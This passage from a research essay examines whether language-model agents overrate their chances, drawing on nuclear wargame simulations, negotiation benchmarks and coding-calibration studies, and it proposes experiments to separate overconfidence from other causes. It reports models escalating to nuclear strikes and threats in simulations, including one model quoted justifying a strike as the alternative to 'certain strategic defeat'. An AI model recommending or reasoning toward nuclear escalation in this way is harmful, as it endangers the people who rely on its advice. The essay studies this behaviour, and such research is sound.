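Deadlines can make escalation reasonable for a player that expects to lose. Across the tournament, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 points without a deadline to 200 with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn. It acknowledged that using a nuclear weapon was extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited strike and won. A player in that position may launch a strike that it thinks has only a 20% chance of success, because it expects certain defeat if it waits. An observer who saw only the strike could easily mistake it for overconfidence.

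The wording of a scenario can also make a model more likely to use force. Players in Payne's First Strike scenario read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini launched a full strategic strike by turn 4. If it estimated a high chance of winning by striking first, that estimate came from the briefing. In another scenario, both sides read that their conventional forces were evenly matched, but separate briefings described one side as weaker and the other as stronger. This contradiction would make it hard for a player to estimate its chance of winning accurately.

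Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested wording more systematically. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76 written crises with five options each, from no escalation to nuclear use. The crises had no winner, and no opponent responded to the models' choices. The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, but threatened it in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The added sentences had no significant effect on the other five models.

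Changing the country had a larger effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical crises. The United States would normally have the better chance of winning a war, so the models chose these options more often for the side with worse prospects. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may be strategically appropriate, and some of the models' answers referred to the real policies of the countries they were advising.

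*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) most clearly separates what a model does from how it rates its chances. The model advises Alpha, the only side with nuclear weapons, in a contest over a fictional resource. The researchers wrote the first nine rounds in advance, and the model decides only the tenth. A launch eliminates the opponent and ends the game, so the model has little room to misjudge whether a strike will work. Only the language of the prompt varies. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

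Assigned personalities matter in some simulations. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) had models lead two fictional countries that both claimed a province. "Doves" were told to avoid war at all costs, and "hawks" were told to pursue their national aims even if that meant starting a war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks. The instructions changed the leaders' goals but not the military situation. Lamparth and colleagues, however, found that models could not account for the backgrounds of individual players, perhaps because a background is a much weaker instruction than a goal.

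In Payne's game, Alpha's leader was cautious and concerned about his image, while Beta's was unpredictable and tolerated high risk. Payne argues that these roles did not determine the results, because each model played both and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the roles don't explain the differences between models. But the roles may still have made all three models more aggressive, since every game had a risk-taking leader on one side and each leader read an intelligence report describing the other as dangerous.

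League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that models escalate because of the objective the game sets. In their wargame, two nuclear powers with a border dispute could make any move and set their own goals, and they avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without even a nuclear demonstration. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed. Red fought when it was given an objective but not when its odds improved. They ran each version just a few times, so this result is only a lead to follow up.

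A second difference from Payne's set-up is that their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Hogan and Brennen's players did too, and two hawks still fought in 70% of games. This suggests that free-form moves alone do not prevent war, and fits the idea that goals matter more. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a London defence institute, describes AI simulations that most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, so not every design produces near-universal nuclear use.

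A model may also escalate because it imitates its training texts. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on such texts could reproduce their recommendations without estimating any odds. League and Dawson saw something similar in Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Rivera and colleagues had already suggested the strategic literature in the training data as a cause, but nobody has yet isolated its effect.

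Finally, the players may not treat the losses as real. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton, who suggests that models may not understand stakes as humans do. In the bargaining model, the losses both sides expect from war keep small disagreements about the odds from leading to fighting. A player that sees nuclear war as points in a game expects no real losses, so it may fight over a tiny disagreement about the odds, or even when the sides agree on them. Johnson and colleagues had the same worry about people in wargames. Rivera and colleagues told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences, but the agents may not have behaved as they would if this were true.

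Some escalation may not reflect a settled judgement. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24% of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Unless the model's estimates of the odds varied just as much between runs, something other than those estimates caused the answers to change.

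Overconfidence could still contribute alongside any of these causes, but escalation alone is weak evidence for it. In the available comparisons, researchers changed how much the players escalated by altering goals or language or by adding sentences, and no one showed that these changes affected the players' view of their chances.

### Asking for the odds every turn

One added question could narrow this down: how likely are you to win? Two would be better, because a decision to escalate depends on the difference between two chances. Let e be the player's chance of winning if it escalates, h its chance if it holds back, and c the extra cost of escalating as a share of the value of winning. For a player that is neutral about risk, escalating makes sense when

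e − h > c.

Suppose c is 10%. A player losing near a deadline may put h at 0% and e at 20%, so it should escalate even though it expects to lose. A player in a strong position may put h at 85% and e at 90%, so it should hold back even though it is very confident. A single win estimate would make the second player look more dangerous.

An experimenter could check the estimates by copying the game at that turn, making the player escalate in a hundred copies and hold back in another hundred, and letting the models finish each one. If the losing player's true chance after escalating is only 5%, its estimate of 20% led it to take a bad gamble. If the true chance is 20%, it judged correctly, and lowering its estimate would make its decision worse.

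The explanations for escalation predict different answers:

| Reason for escalating | What the estimates should look like | What should reduce escalation |
|---|---|---|
| The player overrates its chances | Higher than the win rate in replays | Learning the true odds |
| A deadline leaves it little to lose | Low, and lowest for holding back | Removing the deadline |
| Its role or objective calls for force | Much the same after a change of role | A different role or objective |
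| The rules make conceding pointless | Little connection with whether it concedes | Credit for a compromise |
| The losses do not seem real | Possibly accurate | Making losses count in the result |

League and Dawson have proposed a suitable experiment. They would use one fixed version of a model in one scenario and vary whether players write their own moves and whether the game gives them a goal. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. Asking players to estimate their chances of winning in every run would show whether having a goal changes those estimates or only the players' moves.

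Researchers should put the question to a private copy of the player before the player chooses its signal or action, so that the answer cannot affect the game. In Payne's simulation, players had to rate the risk of misreading their opponent, and the software apparently used that rating to set the probability of an accident at 5%, 10% or 15%. Reporting a higher risk would therefore have made an accident more likely. Players also had to explain how their action fitted their forecast in the same response as the action, which may lead them to justify a choice they have already made.

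A tournament of this size could detect a general tendency to overrate one's chances. Accurate opening estimates would average 50%, as in the debates. The average of 42 estimates would have a margin of error of about 5 points if they were independent and varied about as much as Prasad and Nguyen's self-play bets. Comparing one group of estimates with actual results is harder, because a win rate from 21 games has a margin of error of about 21 points.

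Threats would provide many more outcomes to check estimates against. In Payne's tournament, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. If players had estimated this chance before acting, and their estimates had averaged 50%, they would have overrated their power to intimidate by 25 percentage points. This estimate is narrower than an estimate of winning, but a player who believes the opponent will back down could well make a dangerous threat.

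### What the public data allow

Payne has published his code and full results, with 90 pieces of information for each turn. These include self-ratings, forecasts, confidence levels, private reasoning, actions and territory, but no win probability. Anyone can therefore make the missing comparison between self-rated forecasting ability and accuracy, and check whether high-confidence forecasts were more accurate than the rest. It should also be possible to score forecasts against what the opponent chose before any accident, and to separate games with deadlines from those without.

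Researchers could also show a fresh copy of the model a recorded turn and ask for its chance of winning, as they could with Game Arena's chess records. The answer would be the model's estimate from that position, though not necessarily the original player's estimate when it acted. This would be better than extracting estimates from the players' private reasoning, as Prasad and Nguyen did with their debaters' notes, because the players use phrases such as "commanding but dangerous" that are too vague for that method to work well.

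Rivera and colleagues have released their data and code too, but their simulation would first need a definition of success, such as whether an attack makes the other nation withdraw. Jensen and colleagues published the models' answers with short rationales but no outcomes. The rationales could show how often models mention their prospects at all. Payne's games already have outcomes, and the main obstacle is access to the models. Payne ran two of the three models under names that do not specify a dated version, and one of those was a preview release, so a researcher who repeats the question later may be asking a different model.

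## Measuring in negotiations

A buyer and a seller can both gain from agreeing on a price, so neither has a chance of "winning" to estimate. To decide whether to accept an offer or hold out, a negotiator has to estimate what it would get by walking away and the other side's reservation price, which is the worst deal that side would accept. The difference between the two is the gain a deal would create. The negotiator also has to estimate its share of that gain and how likely the two sides are to agree at all.

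Suppose a seller can get 80 for a machine from a dealer, and a buyer can get the same machine elsewhere for 120. Any price in between suits both, and a deal creates a gain of 40. The buyer offers 100. If the seller holds out for more, there is a 75% chance that they will still agree, and a deal would then give her 60% of the gain on average, which means a price of 104. Holding out is therefore worth

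w + q × s × (L − w) = 80 + 0.75 × 0.6 × 40 = 98,

where w is the value of walking away, q the chance of agreement, s her share and L the buyer's limit. She should take the 100. The buyer should hope that she does, because a price of 100 saves him 20, and he would save only 12 on average if she held out.

| The seller's error | What she thinks holding out is worth |
|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| Expects 80% of the gain instead of 60% | 104 |
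| Puts the chance of agreement at 90% instead of 75% | 101.6 |
| Thinks the buyer would pay 130 instead of 120 | 102.5 |
| Thinks the dealer would pay 90 instead of 80 | 103.5 |

Any one of these errors is enough to make her refuse. Refusing costs her 2 and the buyer 8 on average, because the deal falls through a quarter of the time and the whole gain disappears.

In a lawsuit, walking away from settlement talks means going to trial, so the value of walking away depends on what each side thinks the judge will decide. Lawsuits are therefore a good place to look for this error in people.

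### What people expected from a judge

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a series of experiments in which people played the two sides of a lawsuit. Plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did, although both had read the same case file. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that self-serving judgements cause negotiations to fail, and that the bias comes from reading evidence selectively.

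In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both students read the same 27 pages about the case, privately guessed what a real judge had awarded, and were rewarded for accurate guesses. The judge had awarded $30,560. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle. They exchanged sealed offers every five minutes, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees whenever an exchange failed to produce a settlement. If they never settled, the judge's award applied.

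The 39 pairs that settled started with predictions only $6,562 apart on average. In the 10 pairs that failed to settle, the plaintiff's prediction was $41,800 higher than the defendant's. Judging by the average legal costs, a pair that never settled paid about $50,000 in fees between them, so even with a $41,800 gap, there was a settlement in the first exchange that both sides would have preferred to not settling. After one failed exchange, settling could save them only about $40,000, which was less than the gap, so no such settlement remained.

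Half the students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before they made their predictions. This cut the average gap from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments, because they expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves.

Listing weaknesses may have made the students more willing to compromise, as well as correcting their predictions. Among those who did it, the remaining gap between a pair's predictions was no longer associated with how long the pair took to settle. The study still clearly shows what overrating looks like in a negotiation. Each side predicts a result that favours it, and the pairs whose predictions are furthest apart fail to agree.

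The bias does not require a personal stake. Stark and Milyavsky, who gave a similar task to 468 law students, note that earlier research had found it in lawyers and law students representing someone else. Most language-model negotiators also represent someone else.

### Models rarely fail to agree

If model negotiators overrated their prospects in this way, they should often fail to reach deals that would suit both sides. Mostly they don't.

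Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Each side lost between 10% and 60% of its profit with every round of delay, and both sides knew these rates. Liang and Xu compared the results with what would happen if both sides drew the correct inferences from each other's offers and played their best strategies (a Bayesian benchmark).

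| Models, each playing itself | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible gain, ignoring delay | Deals worse than no deal for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | not applicable |

The models agreed in 98.9% of these negotiations but took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark. After subtracting losses from delay, they kept only 66% of the possible gain. Liang and Xu traced the delay to sellers' opening offers, although delay could also be a mild symptom of overrating, with each side holding out until it learns that the other will not give way. Sellers who moved first proposed an average of 60.5 units, about midway between the high and low levels of demand, whereas the benchmark strategy was to make an offer that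 would reveal which type of buyer they faced. The flagship models bargained longest and lost almost nothing in the terms of their deals.

Accepting a deal worse than no deal is the opposite of the mistake in the priced example. Two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, made nearly all of these deals, despite instructions to reject any contract that lost money. In 79% of them, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. A buyer who overrates the deal itself will agree too often, so optimism does not always lead to impasse.

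The models also divided the gain more evenly than the benchmark. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's benchmark share was 13% of the gain, but model buyers got 40%. When delay hurt the seller more, the buyer's benchmark share was 91%, but model buyers got 71%. A stronger side that overrated its position is unlikely to have accepted so much less than its benchmark share. The weaker side, however, may have overrated its own position and won a better deal by bargaining.

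An agreement rate near 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because failing to agree left both sides with nothing and a profitable deal always existed. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models, among them Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, negotiate a price with a programmed opponent, and included cases in which no price could suit both sides. Twelve of the models never agreed to an impossible deal, and the other did so in 0.17% of cases, so recent models can walk away. When a deal was possible, all but GPT-4o-mini reached one at least 95% of the time.

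Those deals were often too generous to the opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 got the largest share of the gain overall and closed 99% of the possible deals, but earned only about three-quarters of what the best strategy would have earned against the same opponent. Because it missed so few deals, almost all of the shortfall must have come from accepting worse prices than necessary.

GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the possible deals and kept only 36% of the gain in the deals it did make. The low share suggests that it didn't miss deals by demanding too much, because a tough bargainer should get good terms when the other side gives in.

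### Tough as a buyer, soft as a seller

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models each negotiate a house sale 100 times against a copy of itself. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000, and neither knew the other's limit. People in an earlier study with the same set-up typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits.

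As buyers, all four models anchored their offers at $225,000, the seller's minimum price. Shah and colleagues estimated the anchor from a curve fitted to all of a player's offers, so it may differ from the actual first bid. Some sellers revealed their limits early, against instructions. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain from the deal. The typical price was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

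Shah and colleagues see the buyers' anchoring on the seller's minimum as a failure to assert value. But offering that minimum is a hard bargain for the buyer, and it worked, so it was the seller who failed to assert value. Because the same model played both roles, a general tendency to overrate itself cannot explain both the buyer's low offer and the seller's concession. That tendency would have made the seller hold out too.

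The models' concessions also varied with their role. Shah and colleagues scored rigidity from 0, for steady concessions throughout, to 1, for a single short burst. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, compared with 0.64 for people. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller, slightly above the human 0.72, yet typically conceded all the way to its own floor. This is possible because the score measures how concessions are spread over time, not how large they are.

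Shah and colleagues then varied each side's alternatives and time pressure, which should change the value of walking away. The models mostly didn't adjust their bargaining in response. When they also had details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, whether the seller was strong or weak. As a buyer, o4-mini made its sharpest concessions when it had the advantage. These models may have misestimated the value of their alternatives, or estimated it correctly but not used it in bargaining.

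### More cautious offers than people make

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a game where three players traded coloured chips whose value differed from player to player. The researchers had 216 people play, then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian program. Each type of player played only against its own kind.

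People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other models usually accepted these offers. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o's groups achieved 62% of the possible gain and people achieved 59%, so the gains alone would not have shown how differently they traded.

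The Bayesian program asked for more than it gave and was often refused, but it earned the most, between 74% and 80% of the possible gain. It estimated the chance that another player would accept each trade and weighed that against its own profit. Refusals therefore don't prove that an agent overrates its chances either, since a rational proposer may risk being refused, as in Slantchev and Tarar's model.

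Both language models date from 2024, but the pattern is not limited to them. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies of strategic games and found that models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people.

### Why an offer does not reveal a belief

An offer depends on a negotiator's goals as well as its expectations, so offers alone don't show that model negotiators underrate their prospects, just as escalation alone doesn't show overconfidence.

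Suppose the seller with the dealer's offer of 80 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If she thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120, a demand of y succeeds with probability (120 − y) / 40 and gains her y − 80, so her best demand is 100. If she thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 100, her best demand is 90. But she should also demand 90 if she holds the first, more hopeful belief and values reaching any agreement at an extra 20. A model trained to be agreeable might well put such a value on agreement. An observer who sees only the demand of 90 cannot tell whether she is pessimistic about the buyer's limit or keen to agree.

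Tactics add to the problem when a negotiation has several rounds. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between flagship models from different companies, Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the gain. All 1,440 of these negotiations produced a deal, and Gemini ended with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. It may have expected to get 90%, or asked for that much in order to get 60%.

Instructions can change how a model bargains even when the stakes stay the same. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to be cunning and insulting when dividing $100 with an ordinary copy of GPT-4. The model with this persona got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average take stayed at about $49 because the persona also caused more games to end with nothing for either side.

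A model may understand what the other side wants and still not use that knowledge when it bargains. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents formed fairly accurate beliefs about what their partners wanted, but the final price depended mainly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much each agent cared about price.

### What models believe about the other side

Researchers have asked model negotiators what the other side wants and would accept, but apparently never what price or share the models expect for themselves. The answers about the other side still provide one of the four estimates in the priced example.

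Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had models from two families negotiate job offers and supply contracts with five issues each. Each side could score up to 100 points and would accept no less than about 30. Of the 160 negotiations, 96.2% ended in a deal. They then gave a model one side's information and the transcript, and asked it to estimate the other side's minimum. The estimates were off by 22.9 points on average.

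The researchers report only the size of these errors, but one of their side experiments shows their direction. Describing the partner as senior instead of junior raised the model's estimates by 1.10 points and its errors by 1.09. Raising an estimate increases its error only if the estimate was already too high, so nearly all the estimates must have been too high. On average, the model's estimate of what the partner needed was about 53 points, when 30 would have been enough.

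This is the opposite of the error that leads to a refused deal. It is like a seller greatly underestimating how much the buyer can pay, and it would make a negotiator ask for too little. The model may have made this error because it treated the other side's demands as its minimum acceptable terms, although negotiators nearly always ask for more than their minimum. However, a single model answered all the questions, and only after the talks had ended, so the result may not hold for other models or for estimates made before the first offer.

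The same model's guesses about its partner's priorities were also biased toward its own. When Li and colleagues changed the model's payoffs but kept the transcript the same, it named the partner's top priority correctly 67% of the time if its payoffs matched the partner's and 52% if they were reversed. Its average confidence was nearly the same for right answers (54%) and wrong ones (52%).

Zhang and colleagues asked models in every round what they believed about the opponent's limit, urgency and bargaining stance. Over ten rounds, the average error stayed level or grew for every recent model. They then gave models the correct probabilities, which for Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap between its earnings and those of the best strategy. Telling it the opponent's actual limit, urgency and stance closed the rest.

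### Asking both sides what they expect

In a direct test, the experimenter would ask a private copy of each negotiator three questions before the first offer and again after every round. If you reach a deal, what price do you expect? How likely are you to reach one? What is the worst price the other side would accept? If walking away leads to an uncertain outcome, such as a trial, the experimenter should also ask how much the negotiator expects that outcome to be worth.

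The first question asks for a price because a negotiator who doesn't know the other side's limit can't work out its share of the gain. The experimenter knows both limits and can convert the answer. Suppose that in many negotiations like the one over the machine, sellers expect an average price of 108, buyers expect 96, and the deals average 101. The sellers' estimates are 7 too high and the buyers' are 5 too low. Converted to shares, the sellers' estimates are 70% of the gain and the buyers' are 60%, which adds up to 130%. This is mutual optimism in a negotiation, and the experimenter can detect it without knowing what a fair split would be. As in the dice game, each side has private information, so the experimenter has to average over all the negotiations that end in a deal.

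The repeated questions test for the kind of drift seen in the debates. If sellers' expected prices fall round after round, their first estimates were too high, and they should have known that at the time.

Testing the second question requires negotiations that fail reasonably often. In Liang and Xu's set-up, a model could say 99% every time and look almost perfectly calibrated. Cases where the range of acceptable prices is narrow or empty would separate a model that can foresee failure from one that always expects a deal. *TERMS-Bench* already includes both kinds and collects beliefs every round, so adding the missing questions would take little work.

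An even simpler experiment would apply Babcock and colleagues' method to models almost unchanged, with no negotiation. Two copies of a model would get the same case file, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant, and each would estimate what the judge awarded. A third copy with no role would show which side is biased. The case should be new, because models may have read the published one, including the award. With people, 26 pairs were enough to reveal a clear gap between the two sides' estimates.

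The experimenter could then ask the copies to list the weaknesses of their own case before estimating. Doing this nearly closed the gap between the students' estimates. It may help models less, since Prasad and Nguyen's debaters were still 20 points too confident after considering why their opponent could win.

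## Checking estimates against solo tasks and against decisions

An agent that overrates its chances against an opponent may overrate its chances at everything. If a model gives itself a 75% chance of winning a contest between equals, and also a 75% chance of completing coding tasks that it completes half the time, the opponent isn't causing the error. An agent may also state an inflated estimate but ignore it when deciding what to do, so correcting the estimate would not change its behaviour. An experimenter can check for both problems by giving the same agent tasks without an opponent and by comparing its estimates with its choices.

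### Overconfidence without an opponent

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python problems. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model's estimates were too high on average, though most models gave higher estimates for the problems they could solve than for those they couldn't. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but there was no such trend among the Llama or GPT models.

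The researchers' next experiment resembles a contest between equals because they fixed the success rate at 50%. They collected 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and drew equally from the two pools to make 512 sequences of nine contracts. (They adjusted the pools for two models released later.) A model estimated its chance of completing each contract, then accepted or declined it. It earned $1 for working code and lost $1 for faulty code. After each accepted contract, the model learned the result, and it could see its full record when making the next decision. The researchers also told the model in its instructions that a past failure on an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

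On the ninth contract, every model still put its average chance of success above 50%. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, which is the right rate, but it didn't always choose the right contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

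Some models also became more confident during longer tasks. Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 real software issues to fix, with up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) for each, and asked for a new estimate after every call. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to complete than on tasks they failed, so at first their estimates separated the two well. The estimates later separated them less well, as confidence on the failed tasks caught up. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

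A model's confidence can rise even when it works alone, so rising confidence in a debate is not enough to show that having an opponent makes models overconfident.

Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall during coding tasks, as in the Claude Opus 4.5 case described earlier. One possible reason is that they had a separate copy of the model read the record so far and look for signs of confusion, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the suspicion that the debaters bet too high partly because they had just argued their own case.

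Before and after the attempts, Kaddour and colleagues' models were badly overconfident too:

| Model | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate on reviewing the finished code | Estimate when told to look for bugs | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered all three models' average estimates by 12 to 15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of working. A reviewer looking for bugs traced what happened to the new field, found that a later step would drop it from the output, and gave the fix 25%. The fix failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad code about equally. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on code that failed and 5 on code that worked,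 and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Larger drops on failing code would suggest better judgement, but with only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

A model can also be overconfident about another model's work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own code a 74% chance of success on average and Gemini's code 51%. Gemini gave its own code 72% and GPT's code 91%, although GPT had succeeded on only 35% of the full set of tasks. Gemini seems to overrate code in general. In a contest, such an agent might overrate both sides, and the two errors could partly cancel in its win estimate. An agent that is overconfident on solo tasks therefore won't necessarily overrate its chances of winning.

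### People and chatbots on the same questions

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots five tasks, including the sketch-guessing game described earlier. Two of the others were quizzes with two possible answers to each question, so guessing gets half of them right. One had 22 questions about popular culture, and the other had 30 about life at an unnamed university, where nobody could look up the answers. In each quiz, 110 people took part and each chatbot played 100 times. After practice questions with feedback, the players predicted how many they would get right, then estimated their scores again after the quiz.

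| Player | Popular culture: predicted | Actual | Estimated afterwards | University: predicted | Actual | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 52% | 44% | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 63% | 78% | 76% | 54% | 76% |
| Gemini Flash (1.5, then 2.0) | 67% | 45% | 75% | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | 64% | 73% | 68% | 63% | 64% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 60% | 62% | 60% | 47% | 58% |

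GPT-4o overestimated its score by 15 points in one quiz and 21 in the other, while Claude Sonnet underestimated its score by 9 points in one and was almost exactly right in the other. Overconfidence is common among models but not universal, so the baseline has to come from the model being tested.

Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the study reported that only people seemed able to adjust their expectations after a task. That was true of the sketch game but not of the popular-culture quiz. After that quiz, people thought they had done worse than a coin toss would have, while both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their real scores.

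Cash and colleagues also had people and chatbots predict the winners of American football games, contests in which they were not competing. ChatGPT estimated that it would be right 67% of the time and was right 66% of the time. Google's Bard estimated 66% and got 57%, and people estimated 59% and got 61%. The chatbots made predictions only once a week for about ten weeks, so their figures are rough.

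### Subtracting the solo error

To find out how much of an agent's overestimate is specific to contests, an experimenter can subtract its error on solo tasks:

contest-specific error = (mean win estimate − win rate) − (mean solo estimate − solo success rate).

Suppose a model wins half its self-play games and completes half its solo tasks, but its estimates average 75% in self-play and 70% on the solo tasks. It overestimates by 25 points in self-play and 20 points on solo tasks, so only 5 points are specific to the contest. If another model with the same success rates also averages 75% in self-play but 52% on the solo tasks, 23 points are specific to the contest.

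The success rates need to match because overestimation depends on difficulty, as Moore and Healy explained for quizzes. When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed its finished code, it overestimated its success rate by 55 points on tasks where the actual rate was 22%. In self-play, the largest possible overestimate is 50 points, so subtracting the solo overestimate would give −5 even if the model were always certain of winning. Barkan and colleagues' contracts avoid this problem and show how to set the solo success rate at exactly 50%, by choosing tasks whose outcomes are already known.

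Some models appear in both the university quiz and Prasad and Nguyen's debates, so we can subtract a model's quiz error from its debate error to estimate the error specific to the contest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began its self-play debates by putting its chance of winning at 56%, which was 6 points too high, and predicted a quiz score 1 point too low. The difference is 7 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash began at 43%, which was 7 points too low, and its quiz prediction was 4 points too high, for a difference of −11 points. Each model placed only twelve of those opening bets, and trivia is a poor match for debating policy, so these results mostly illustrate the arithmetic.

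The four chatbots predicted an average score of 64.5% on the university quiz, almost the same as the 64.1% average opening bet in self-play debates. They actually averaged 55% on the quiz, so they overestimated by 9 points, compared with 14 in the debates, where the average chance of winning is 50%. If the two groups of models were comparable, only about 5 points of the opening overestimate would come from the contest. The models may simply give a number in the sixties when they don't know much.

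A proper test would use the same models, the same answer format and similar activities for solo tasks and contests. For example, a model could estimate its chances of solving chess puzzles that it solves half the time, and then its chances of winning games against a copy of itself. If the average estimate in each setting has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the difference between the averages has a margin of √(3² + 3²), or about 4 points, so an error of 2 or 3 points that occurs only in contests would be hard to detect.

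The model should also have comparable information in both tasks. A model told that it is playing its own copy can work out that its chance of winning is 50%, but it can't work out from a puzzle alone that it solves half of all such puzzles. An error of the same size would therefore be harder to excuse in self-play. To make the comparison fairer, the experimenter could tell the model its record on similar puzzles.

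Even if an agent is no more overconfident in contests than on solo tasks, its win estimate is still too high, and it will demand too much if it acts on that estimate. The comparison matters for choosing a remedy, because general calibration training might reduce an error that appears in both settings.

### Do models act on their estimates?

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions to accept or decline contracts made sense given their own estimates. At each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for the threshold estimate that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds accounted for nearly all of the decisions, so the choices were roughly rational. The models lost money mainly because their estimates were too high.

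The thresholds also indicate how much a model minds losing. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If u(w) is the value the model places on a total profit of w dollars, and t is the threshold at that profit, then

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a model that has made no profit so far and accepts only when its chance of success is above 70% has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0 at that threshold. This gives u(−1) ≈ −2.3, so losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse by this measure.

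Three features of the study call for caution about this result. The researchers chose each threshold to fit the decisions, so a model that accepted 95% of contracts regardless of its estimates would still match a threshold of zero 95% of the time. Each model also wrote its estimate and its decision on the same line, which makes it easy to match one to the other. And the instructions told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could raise the threshold even in a model with no aversion to losses.

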